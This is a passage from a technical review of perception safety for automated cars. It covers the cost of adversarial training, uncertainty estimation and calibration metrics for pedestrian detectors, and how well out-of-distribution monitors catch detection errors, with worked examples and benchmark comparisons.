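But this calculation treats all errors alike, and an attacker would choose a place where an error causes a crash. Suppose only one in a hundred of the extra errors on ordinary images involves someone in the car's path, while every attack does. The break-even share for PBCAT then falls from one image in 50 to about one in 5,000. That is still a lot of attacks, but a manufacturer may also want protection against a rare attack that could hit many cars at the same junction.

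The engineers who left hardening out of the train's safety case and those who prescribed adversarial training for cars disagree mainly about how likely an attack is. Pavlitska and colleagues' feasibility rating for the sticker on a vehicle measures how easy the attack is, not how often anyone will try it.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, doubt that the usual benchmark represents a practical threat. Its attacks alter images so strongly that even simple methods detected nearly all of them, and detection became easier at higher resolutions. Other attacks were much harder to detect and succeeded about as often. The detection results suggest that a separate check for altered images could replace some of the adversarial training, but Willers and colleagues point out that an attacker can target the check as well.

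Halmosi and colleagues regard vulnerability to adversarial attacks as a clue that networks rely on fundamentally flawed features. If so, removing the vulnerability might also prevent ordinary errors, which would be useful even if nobody attacked the system. But the lower scores on unaltered images show that current adversarial training does not reliably prevent those errors.

A car with several sensors may have other protection, because a printed pattern does not change a radar echo, but this depends on how the car combines its sensors. The simulated car in Borg and colleagues' study brakes only if the network detects a pedestrian, so a pattern that hides someone from the network would also prevent braking.

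## Do uncertainty estimates reveal when a detector is wrong?

A detector still makes errors after augmentation and adversarial training. Reliable confidence output, the mitigation that Willers and colleagues matched to the most concerns, is meant to warn the car of these errors. But Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) point out in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that ordinary training makes networks overconfident, because the labels put all the probability on one class.

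### How engineers get an uncertainty estimate

The cheapest method, temperature scaling, leaves the network alone and corrects its scores. In a detector that scores each box separately, it divides the raw score z by a constant T:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

Without scaling, T is 1. Engineers run the trained detector on labelled images kept out of training and pick the T that best fits the hits and false alarms they observe. A T above 1 pulls all confidences towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The woman in the dark coat has a confidence of 0.41, which corresponds to a raw score of −0.364. With T = 2, her confidence becomes 0.455, just above the threshold of 0.448, so the car would brake. Lowering the threshold to 0.397 on the old scores would have the same effect, and either change lets in more false alarms. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which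 popularised the method, found it was often the most effective of the simple corrections as well as the fastest.

In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers run the network several times with random parts switched off, which they normally do only in training. Five runs on the woman might give 0.20, 0.60, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.35. The average is still 0.41, but the spread suggests the network's answer is unstable. In theory, this approximates averaging over many plausible networks.

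A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. Engineers average the networks' outputs and treat disagreement as uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (2020), Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues got good results from 5 networks and slightly better ones from 7. Dropout needed 10 to 20 runs and improved a little more with 100.

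Two other methods need only one run. With learned confidence, the network has an extra output c between 0 and 1, and the training procedure mixes the correct answer y into the prediction p:

p′ = c × p + (1 − c) × y.

A low c therefore reduces the ordinary loss, but training adds a penalty of −λ ln(c), where λ is a weight that the engineers choose. If the network gives the correct sign a probability of 0.4, its loss is −ln(0.4), or 0.92. With c = 0.5, the mixed prediction is 0.7 and its loss is 0.36. With λ = 0.5, the penalty adds 0.35, for a total of 0.71, which is still below 0.92. Training thus lowers c on images that the network gets wrong.

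Evidential deep learning predicts an amount of evidence for each class instead of predicting class probabilities directly. If K classes have evidence e₁ to e_K and S is the sum of all (e + 1), the probability of class k is (e_k + 1)/S. The lack of evidence, called vacuity, is K/S. With three classes and evidence of 27, 0 and 0, S is 30, the leading class has a probability of 0.93 and the vacuity is 0.1. With no evidence for any class, each has a probability of one third and the vacuity is 1.

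Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the output of any network. Suppose engineers want boxes that completely contain a pedestrian 95% of the time. They take 999 pedestrians that the detector found in held-out images and measure how far each true box sticks out beyond the predicted one. They then take the 950th smallest distance, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. If it is 12 pixels, the software adds 12 pixels to every side of every new box. On average, the enlarged boxes will contain at least 95% of the pedestrians that the detector finds, however poor the network is, as long as the new pedestrians come from the same distribution as the 999.

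| Method | Network runs per image | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | the boxes keep their order |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 to 100 | nothing about the error rate |
| Deep ensemble | 5 to 7 | nothing about the error rate |
| Learned confidence, evidential learning | 1, after retraining | nothing about the error rate |
| Conformal prediction | 1 | a chosen average coverage, if conditions do not change |

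The simulated car processes ten images a second, so twenty dropout runs per image would require 200 network runs a second, and an ensemble of five networks would require 50. The car would need fewer runs if it used these methods only after a radar alarm.

Only the conformal guarantee concerns errors, but it holds on average, so the 5% of objects that fall outside their boxes could all be children at dusk. Engineers can calibrate separately for children or for dusk, but then they need enough labelled examples of each.

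### Calibration error and its bins

Researchers usually judge confidence scores by their calibration. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / n) × |a_b − c_b|

- n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total.
- a_b is the share of predictions in the bin that are right.
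- c_b is their average confidence.

For detectors, a_b is the precision in the bin, and researchers call the result the detection calibration error (D-ECE).

The number of bins can completely change the calibration error. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.55, of which 80 are correct, and 100 with a confidence of 0.95, of which 70 are correct. With ten bins, the gap between confidence and precision is 0.25 for both groups, so the calibration error is 0.25. With one bin, the average confidence and the precision are both 0.75, so the error is zero. Too many bins can instead make a well-calibrated detector look miscalibrated. If a bin holds a single box with a confidence of 0.7, the precision can only be 0 or 1, so the gap is 0.7 or 0.3, and it averages 0.42 even when the detector is perfectly calibrated.

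Calibration errors from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers used the same bins, thresholds and rule for counting a detection as correct. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) used 20 bins for confidence alone. When it also sorted boxes by position and size, it used five bins for each of the five quantities, or 3,125 cells in total. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) used 25 bins and averaged the result over twelve confidence thresholds.

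### A perfectly calibrated network that cannot find its errors

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images, gets 950 right and always gives a confidence of 0.95. All its predictions fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.95, so its calibration error is zero. But its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. A car that accepts predictions with confidence above 0.9 would accept all 50 errors, and a car that requires 0.96 would reject every prediction. Using the confidence to detect errors gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

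Another network could also get 950 of 1,000 images right, with a confidence of 0.7 on each right answer and 0.6 on each wrong one. Its calibration error would be very high, at 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.315. But a confidence threshold of 0.65 would flag all 50 errors and no right answers.

Calibration and error detection are different properties, and a method can improve one without the other. In one test in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), recalibration cut a detector's calibration error from 0.153 to about 0.02, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision, stayed at 0.920. The confidence scores matched the detector's observed precision more closely, but the detector was no better at ranking real objects above false alarms.

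### How many errors do the estimates catch?

Aravantinos and Schlicht, engineers at Autonomous Intelligent Driving and Volkswagen, propose judging uncertainty estimates by how many faults they reveal rather than by their exact values. They consider this easier than judging whether an uncertainty of 0.3 is realistic, since nobody has a true value to compare it with. ISO 26262 already uses a similar measure for hardware, called diagnostic coverage, which is the share of faults that a check detects. A team would first list specific faults, such as a missed pedestrian or a car mistaken for a pedestrian, then choose thresholds and count the detected and undetected faults on a test set.

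The argument for the comparison with hardware is that networks fail partly at random, because shifting a pedestrian slightly in the image can change the output unpredictably. This is convincing for a detection that flickers from frame to frame, but less so for a network that misses people in dark coats in every frame, because repeated runs or similar networks may all make the same mistake.

In 2020, Henne and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems ran a test of this kind on whole-image classification rather than detection. They compared the network's ordinary confidence with dropout, ensembles, learned confidence and evidential learning on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small photographs and German traffic signs. For each threshold, they calculated the remaining error rate, which is the share of all images that the system accepts but the network misclassifies, and the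 remaining accuracy rate, which is the share that the system accepts and the network classifies correctly.

Ensembles had the best trade-off on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, rejecting uncertain answers could cut the remaining error rate (accepted wrong answers as a share of all images) from almost 12% to 2%, if the system could tolerate a drop in the remaining accuracy rate (accepted correct answers as a share of all images) from about 88% to 75%. The system would therefore reject about 10 wrong and 13 correct answers in every 100 images, catching about 83% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of about 15%. This is a real reduction in errors, but a car whose perception rejected 23% of its images would spend much of its time in a fallback mode.

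The traffic signs are the closest of the three to driving. On them, the ordinary confidence of a small network did almost as well as dropout and learned confidence, although its curve ended earlier, so it could not reach the lowest error rates. In a larger network, VGG16, ordinary confidence was much worse at separating right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10. Dropout also failed in VGG16, with repeated runs giving almost identical outputs even after the team added more dropout layers. Evidential learning performed so badly on the traffic signs that the team excluded it. The best method on one network may therefore be useless on another, so a team has to repeat the comparison on its own network.

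How well an uncertainty estimate ranks a detector's errors can depend heavily on the test cases. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), an estimate called vacuity scored 0.960 over all of a drone detector's detections, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.714 on isolated crops around them. For another version of the network, the score fell from 0.972 to 0.605. The high scores are therefore poor evidence that vacuity can reveal errors from a single object's appearance.

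### The pedestrian without a box

A classifier always returns an answer whose confidence can be assessed, but a detector that misses a pedestrian usually returns no box for her, and so no confidence score. Temperature scaling then has no score to rescale, and conformal prediction has no box to enlarge. If the detector finds 93% of pedestrians and conformal boxes contain 95% of those it finds, only about 88% of all pedestrians end up inside a box.

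Calibration error doesn't reflect missed objects because it is calculated only from the boxes a detector returns. Suppose a detector is shown 100 pedestrians in clear weather and returns 90 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, of which 81 are correct. In snow, with the same number of pedestrians, it returns 10 such boxes, of which 9 are correct. Its calibration error is zero in both cases, but it misses 19 pedestrians in clear weather and 91 in snow.

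*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) criticises evaluations that count only hits and false alarms, because they ignore background predictions, where the detector judges that there is no object. In one of its comparisons, the probabilities were too low for objects and too high for background, which is dangerous when the detector misses a pedestrian. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues also list the neglect of missed objects among the structural flaws in how detector calibration is usually evaluated.

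Some misses do leave a trace, such as the discarded box of the woman in the dark coat. A system could keep such boxes and treat them as warnings, at the price of more false alarms. A variant of conformal prediction, called conformal risk control, uses this to limit misses. Engineers lower the threshold until the miss rate on held-out images is slightly below their target. With 500 images and a target of 7%, the measured rate R has to satisfy

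(500 × R + 1) / 501 ≤ 0.07,

so R must be at most 6.8%. The average miss rate on new images from the same distribution is then at most 7%. But this does not reveal which pedestrians the detector missed. It also fails if the network returns no box at any score for 10% of them, because then no threshold is low enough.

Ensembles could in principle expose a miss, because one network may find a person whom the others overlook, but merging the networks' boxes can remove this warning. Beemelmanns and colleagues grouped nearby boxes from six networks and removed every group that contained only one box, so a pedestrian found by only one network would be lost. The ensemble's mean average precision was 33.2, compared with 38.3 for the single camera detector, and its boxes were no better calibrated. The team attributes this to the merging, which lumped together neighbouring objects such as traffic cones.

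### Giving empty road a probability

Segmentation networks label every pixel, so they give a probability even where they miss a person. Aravantinos and Schlicht point to work on meta-classification, in which a second, small model predicts whether a segment, a connected patch of pixels with one label, is wrong. Its inputs are several uncertainty measures of the network's output, averaged over the segment. This helps most with segments that should not exist. It helps less when the network labels a distant pedestrian as road, because she becomes part of a huge road segment and hardly changes its averages.

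Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, trained a network to estimate directly how likely a region is to be free of objects. For each pixel, the network outputs an intensity, the expected density of object centres at that point. If Λ is the sum of the intensity over a region, the probability that the region contains no object centre is

P(empty) = e^(−Λ).

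If the strip of road ahead has Λ = 0.05, it is empty with a probability of about 95%. Training penalises the total intensity over the image and rewards intensity at the true object centres, so low intensity where an object stands increases the loss.

Engineers could use a segmentation network to answer a similar question by multiplying its road probabilities over all pixels in the region, treating them as independent. But 1,000 pixels at 0.999 each give a product of only 0.37, so the combined probability would be low even for a clear stretch of road.

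Riedlinger and colleagues tested both approaches on 50 random boxes in each of the 500 Cityscapes validation images. With 1,000-pixel boxes and the DeepLabv3+ segmentation model, the calibration error was 0.2245 for multiplied road probabilities and 0.0029 for the new method. Two standard detectors, whose internal object scores the team treated in the same way, had an error of 0.9915. A fuller version of the new method, which also predicts box sizes and checks whether any object overlaps the region, had errors between 0.07 and 0.11.

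These large differences come from a test that favours the new method. The segmentation network has to predict whether a box contains only road, while the new method has to predict whether it contains an object centre, which is easy for random boxes. A box of 1,000 pixels covers 0.05% of a Cityscapes image, so if the image shows 20 objects, only about 1% of such boxes contain a centre. A network that gave every box a 99% probability of containing no centre would have a calibration error near zero, just like the network that always outputs 0.95. A braking system needs an accurate probability of emptiness at the spots where the detector missed somebody, and calibration error over random boxes does not measure accuracy there.

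The versions of the method that predict boxes were also less accurate than Faster R-CNN, with a mean average precision of 49.4 to 55.5 on persons and vehicles, compared with 59.3. The DeepLabv3+ version was slower, processing 16.2 images a second, compared with 29.4 for a Faster R-CNN of similar size. Riedlinger and colleagues say that their design has not had the years of tuning that standard detectors have had, so part of the gap may close.

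### What happens when conditions change

Engineers fit a calibration method on data from familiar conditions, but they need it most in unfamiliar ones. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested calibration methods on two 3D object detectors, one using six cameras and one using lidar. They fitted each method on 40% of the validation scenes of nuScenes, a driving data set, and tested it on the rest. They then added ten kinds of simulated damage to the sensor data, at three strengths.

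The table shows detection calibration errors in percent. Isotonic regression, one of the calibrators, replaces each score with the precision observed at similar scores, and never maps a higher score to a lower precision.

| Calibration | Camera, normal | Camera, damaged | Lidar, normal | Lidar, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| one temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
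| one temperature per class | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| isotonic regression per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| the same, adjusted for unfamiliarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

On normal data, the camera detector had an error of 9.5 with six dropout runs and 9.1 with an ensemble of six, both slightly worse than with no calibration.

Damage raised every error. In damaged scenes, isotonic regression per class cut the camera detector's error from 13.0 to 7.4, although Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the standard calibrators as close to the uncalibrated detector there. Their description is true for the camera detector with one temperature for all classes. Their own method, in the last row, lowers the confidence of detections whose internal features don't resemble those of correct detections in training. It improved on isotonic regression by only about 0.2 points in damaged scenes. It helped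 more when they calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error was 10.1 without calibration, 5.1 with isotonic regression and 3.6 with their method. The method takes 0.6 or 9 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, depending on its design.

The study's main comparison measures how often the claimed margins around an object's position contain the true position, but it includes no conformal method. For the camera detector with a temperature per class, the average gap between claimed and actual coverage was 1.7 percentage points on normal data and 3.8 on damaged data. For lidar, the gap grew from 1.5 to 5.3 points. Conformal margins fitted on normal data would face the same problem, because their guarantee holds only when new data resemble the calibration data.

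Two studies from other fields found that temperature scaling did not help after the data shifted. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks on satellite images. Under simulated cloud, one group had an average calibration error of 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on chest X-rays from one collection and applied them to another. The temperatures were below 1, so they pushed scores to the extremes and consistently raised the confidence of wrong predictions. Average calibration error would have hidden this, because it went up in some cases and down in others.

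Recalibrating for the new conditions would help, but the usual techniques need labelled images from those conditions, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new domains. A manufacturer that has labelled foggy images can use them to recalibrate the detector or to retrain it, and retraining may prevent some misses that recalibration would not.

### What trackers, sensor fusion and planners gain

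Good uncertainty estimates should help when a car combines sensors. Suppose a pedestrian stands 44 metres away, the radar measures 44 metres with a typical error of 1 metre, and the camera estimates 40 metres with a typical error of 4. The standard method weights each measurement by one over its squared error, so the radar gets a weight of 1, the camera gets 1/16, and the combined estimate is 43.8 metres. If the camera's network underestimates its typical error as 0.5 metres, the camera's weight rises to 4 and the combined estimate falls to 40.8 metres, three metres closer to the car.

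Beemelmanns and colleagues cite better tracking and fusion as a reason for their work, but their experiments measure calibration and detection accuracy. Willers and colleagues propose using calibrated confidence for fusion but don't test it. Aravantinos and Schlicht mention a voter that uses uncertainty to choose between sensors that disagree, and leave it for future research.

The drone study did measure tracking, and accuracy fell from 64.28 to 62.16 after temperature scaling. The detector was already well calibrated, and the fitted T of 0.626 raised its calibration error from 0.051 to 0.058. Scaling also lowered many weak scores, while the tracker still ignored everything below 0.3. If the detector converts its scores with the formula above, this has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.37 on the original scores. Engineers who recalibrate a detector therefore have to reset every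 downstream threshold, or they change the vehicle's behaviour by accident.

A planner can use calibrated confidence to weigh one mistake against another. If engineers judge hitting a pedestrian to be 20 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian in its path is above 1/21, or about 5%. The woman's score of 0.41 is well above that, if 0.41 means that 41% of such boxes contain a person. A planner using this rule might therefore have braked for her when the one with a fixed threshold did not, but it would also have braked for the 59% of such boxes that contain nobody.

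*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) lists ensembles among the methods for proper uncertainty output, and requires any method that supplies safety evidence to be "known to work". A direct test for braking would run the same simulated encounters with and without the uncertainty estimates, and count collisions and needless stops.

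## Do monitors for unfamiliar inputs catch perception errors?

An uncertainty estimate usually applies to a detected object, so a pedestrian the detector missed often has none. Some runtime monitors avoid this problem by scoring how much the camera image, or each of its pixels, differs from the training data. Researchers call inputs that differ in this way out-of-distribution. Engineers hope that the monitor's alarms coincide with the detector's errors.

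### Four ways to score an image

The simplest monitors use the network's output. A classifier calculates a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum over all classes, a step called softmax. The monitor then raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. Suppose a network with three classes gives an ordinary car the raw scores 12, 7 and 7, and gives a sofa on the road 5, 0 and 0. The highest probability is 98.7% in both cases, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The energy score keeps their overall size:

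energy = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K),

where K is the number of classes. It is −12.0 for the car and −5.0 for the sofa, so a threshold of −8 separates them. This works only if unfamiliar objects really do get lower raw scores.

Other monitors measure distance in feature space. They record the average μ and the spread σ of each internal feature over the training images of a class, and calculate how far a new image lies from them:

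distance² = Σ over features i of ((x_i − μ_i) / σ_i)².

Suppose two features of pedestrian images both average 10, with spreads of 1 and 5. An image with values 10 and 15 is at a distance of 1 from the pedestrian class, and an image with values 15 and 10 is at a distance of 5, because each feature's difference from the average is divided by its spread. The Mahalanobis distance, the usual version, also accounts for correlations between features. The monitor uses only the distance to the nearest class.

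Reconstruction monitors, such as the Bosch autoencoder that Valeo tested, rebuild the image and look for differences from the original. For street scenes, some researchers have a network draw a picture from the predicted labels. If the segmentation network labelled a sofa as road, the drawing shows road there, and comparing it with the camera image reveals the sofa. This method takes several steps and is slow.

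Neuron activation monitors compare the values inside a network with those it produced on its training data. One such monitor, Outside-the-Box, stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron for each class. If two neurons ranged from 0 to 4 and from 1 to 6 on pedestrian images, the monitor raises an alarm when a new image classified as a pedestrian produces the values 3 and 7.

Many recent monitors for street scenes also use outlier exposure, in which engineers paste objects from another collection of photographs into the training images and train the network to flag them. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) warn in their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, that a network may overfit to the pasted objects and flag new ones less reliably. Detecting some departures from the design conditions doesn't require a score, because a map shows when the car has left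 its permitted area and a rain sensor detects rain.

### Where the threshold comes from

Engineers have few unfamiliar images but plenty of familiar ones, so they can easily set the monitor's false-alarm rate. For example, they run the monitor on 1,000 familiar images kept out of training and put the threshold just above the 950th-lowest score. The other 50 images trigger alarms, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The rate will stay near 5% while conditions stay the same, but this procedure doesn't measure how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor will catch.

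Benchmarks set a monitor's threshold so that it catches 95% of unfamiliar pixels (95% recall), which requires labels for objects that engineers have not yet encountered. Shoeb and colleagues point out that such labels are rarely available in large numbers, and that some monitors work only within a narrow range of thresholds. A published false-alarm rate at 95% recall is therefore a best case for a car whose engineers had to guess the threshold.

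### Results on road scenes

*Fishyscapes* (2019) introduced the first public benchmark of this kind for urban driving. It combines Cityscapes images that have objects pasted in with Lost & Found, a set of real road hazards recorded with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. The later journal version, *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, concluded that anomaly detection was "far from solved even for ordinary situations". *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) introduced two tracks, an anomaly track for objects of kinds absent from training, anywhere in the image, and an obstacle track for any object on the road, familiar or not.

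These benchmarks score every pixel as a separate case. Average precision is computed from a ranking of the pixels by unfamiliarity, so a random ranking scores about the share of unfamiliar pixels, which is usually tiny.

The estimates from the previous section do badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the survey's comparison on the obstacle track, plain softmax confidence has an average precision of 15.72 and a false-alarm rate of 16.60%. Monte Carlo dropout has an average precision of 4.88 with 50.31% false alarms, and an ensemble has 1.06 with 77.20%, although ensembles were the best method in Henne and colleagues' classification tests.

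Newer monitors are much better. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists a best average precision of 96.59 on the anomaly track and 95.29 on the obstacle track. The table shows the false-alarm rates it lists for five methods, in percent of pixels at 95% recall.

| Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 1.98 | 0.20 | 2.70 |
| LARAD | 2.51 | 0.07 | 11.58 |
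| RbA | 11.60 | 0.50 | 6.30 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 14.60 | 0.20 | 4.36 |
| PixOOD | 54.33 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The lowest published rates I would compare with these are 0.05% on the obstacle track and 0.06% on Lost & Found, both from *OoDDINO* (2025).

 

No method ranks first on every test set, and a method's rank on one set is a poor guide to its rank on another. PixOOD wrongly flags 0.30% of the familiar pixels on the obstacle track but 54.33% on the anomaly track. Published tables also give different results for the same method. For RbA on the obstacle track, Mu and colleagues list a false-alarm rate of 0.50%, while the survey lists 0.08%.

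A per-pixel false-alarm rate does not determine how often a car would get a false alarm. If the road covers 600,000 pixels of each image, a rate of 0.05% means an average of 300 wrongly flagged pixels per image. These could form a 300-pixel phantom obstacle in every image, or a 3,000-pixel one in every tenth image, which is still one per second at ten images a second.

Recall per pixel can mislead too. If a scene has one nearby obstacle of 10,000 pixels and ten distant ones of 50 pixels each, a monitor that flags only the nearby one finds 95% of the obstacle pixels but only one of the eleven obstacles. The survey therefore also reports F1, a score out of 100 that counts whole obstacles and penalises both missed and phantom ones. RbA has the highest average precision on the obstacle track, 95.12, but an F1 of only 57.44. The best F1 is 78.40, from a method called LR with a slightly lower average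 precision of 92.00. These scores leave out predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, so small phantom obstacles are not counted.

### What large pretrained models add

Most recent methods build on vision models that other teams trained on very large image collections. DINOv2 learned features from unlabeled images, CLIP learned to match images with text, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines objects. These models were trained on far more kinds of objects than a network trained only on street scenes.

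To measure how much this helps on its own, Shoeb and colleagues put a simple segmentation network on top of DINOv2 and used the highest raw score as the monitor. On the obstacle track, it reached an average precision of 42.73 with 4.26% false alarms. A version with outlier exposure reached 81.51 with 0.99% false alarms, but its accuracy on ordinary classes fell by about 2 points. Cars and pedestrians are much more common than unfamiliar objects such as sofas, so that drop could outweigh the monitor's benefit. LARAD and a few other methods avoid this loss of accuracy by freezing the original network and training a separate branch.

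Pretrained features do not guarantee a good monitor. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) used one large model's features without further training and got an average precision of 50.02 with 61.55% false alarms on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images. The best trained method in its comparison had 95.21 and 2.11%. However, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also avoids retraining and reports an average precision of 92.83 with 2.89% false alarms on the anomaly track. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised the average precision of Mask2Anomaly on Lost & Found from 46.0 to 69.5 by adding language features.

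SAM outlines only what a prompt points to, so in methods that use it, an obstacle without a prompt gets no outline, much like the pedestrian without a box. This may be why LR, which builds on SAM, has the best F1 on another version of Lost & Found but also a false-alarm rate of 100% at 95% recall.

Mu and colleagues argue that existing monitors react to unusual textures, so they fail on familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the driving lane. They made more than 6,000 training images by moving such objects from the roadside onto the road. The resulting monitor did well on the anomaly track but had a false-alarm rate of 11.58% on Lost & Found, which they attribute to its reliance on the surroundings when obstacles are small and isolated.

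Speed is another obstacle, because several leading methods use a backbone with about 200 million parameters or run two large models in sequence. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) is one attempt to make such a monitor efficient enough for vehicles.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

All these benchmarks score a monitor by whether it finds unusual objects. A braking system needs a monitor that finds the detector's errors, which don't always coincide with unusual objects.

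| | Detector is right | Detector is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | adult crossing in daylight, no alarm | woman in a dark coat missed, no alarm |
| Unfamiliar image | pedestrian found in heavy snow, needless alarm | fallen cargo labelled as road, useful alarm |

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge monitors by how well they catch a perception network's errors. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and call everything else out-of-model-scope. Scope depends on the particular network, whereas whether an input counts as "unfamiliar" depends only on the data and on where someone draws the line. To illustrate the problem of drawing that line, they describe a classifier whose accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% on photographs brightened by a certain amount. A monitor that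 rejected all those photographs as unfamiliar would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

They then tested how well a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would work. They paired each of three familiar collections of small images with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with changes such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a monitor that flagged exactly those.

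For new classes, this perfect monitor caught fewer than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median scenario. For the other changes, it caught an even smaller share and also rejected many correct answers. A real monitor can catch some of the remaining errors by flagging familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, but each of those alarms counts as a mistake when the monitor is tested on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

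The 93% depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images is tested on 10,000 of them and 10,000 images of new classes. It misclassifies 630 of the familiar images and all of the new ones, so the perfect monitor catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only 100 images are of new classes, the monitor catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. Unusual objects are rare on most roads, so the monitor could catch a much smaller share of errors there than in the experiment.

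Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the task. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the most errors, but it did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. A team that picks its monitor from an unfamiliarity benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one. When the researchers left out the training images that the network had misclassified, the share of errors Outside-the-Box caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

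These experiments tested classifiers of small images, not detectors on roads. The logical point still applies to detectors, because they also miss people in ordinary scenes, but the experiments didn't measure the size of the gap on roads.

### When the monitor can overrule the network

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, had already measured how a monitor affects the system around it. They tested one reconstruction monitor, Outside-the-Box, and ODIN, which uses the classifier's output after strong temperature scaling and a slight change to the image. The 79 test sets included German traffic signs and everyday photographs with new classes, noise, simulated weather and attacks. The team set all thresholds using only familiar data, as a manufacturer would probably have to.

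They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for random guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 in heavy fog. On the everyday photographs it did better in fog (0.47) than in snow (−0.01). Over all test sets, no monitor was significantly better than the others, and the team concluded that the monitors were "no more accurate than a random monitor".

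In the test that matters more for safety, the monitor could reject the classifier's answer. On familiar traffic signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone but only 0.50 to 0.64 with a monitor, because the monitors rejected many correct answers. On the photographs, the score fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. The monitors also took about 96% of the computing time. The slowest needed 0.22 seconds per image on an ordinary computer, which is too slow for a car that processes ten images a second.

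These monitors are old, and the classifier had only about 100,000 parameters. Current road-scene monitors would probably recognise unusual objects better. However, Ferreira and colleagues measured how many right answers a vehicle loses, and the published scores for current monitors do not include this.

### One million frames

The difference between an unfamiliar input and a perception error matters even for a monitor that appears to perform well. Suppose a car records one million frames, about 28 hours of driving at ten images a second, and 1% of them contain a safety-relevant miss. The monitor flags 80% of those frames and 5% of the rest.

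| | Monitor catches 80% of all misses | Monitor catches 80% only on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a safety-relevant miss | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Misses flagged | 8,000 | 4,250 |
| Misses left | 2,000 | 5,750 |
| False alarms | 49,500 | 49,500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 14% | 8% |

In the first case, the monitor raises 57,500 alarms and leaves 2,000 misses undetected. In the second, half of the misses occur on familiar-looking images, and the monitor flags only 5% of these, the same rate as for any familiar image. It catches 4,000 of the 5,000 misses on unfamiliar inputs and 250 of the 5,000 on familiar-looking ones. On a test set containing only unfamiliar inputs, its recall would be 80% in both cases.

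Lowering the threshold does not solve this. If the monitor cannot distinguish familiar frames that contain a miss from those that don't, flagging 50% of the familiar frames with misses means flagging 50% of all familiar frames.

### What can be said for unfamiliarity

Later work on monitors has largely accepted the criticism. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to aircraft landing by camera, calls out-of-distribution detection "at best, a rough proxy" for errors. It also widens the network's scope to inputs on which the network is acceptably accurate. This suits object detectors better, because a predicted box never matches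 the true one exactly.

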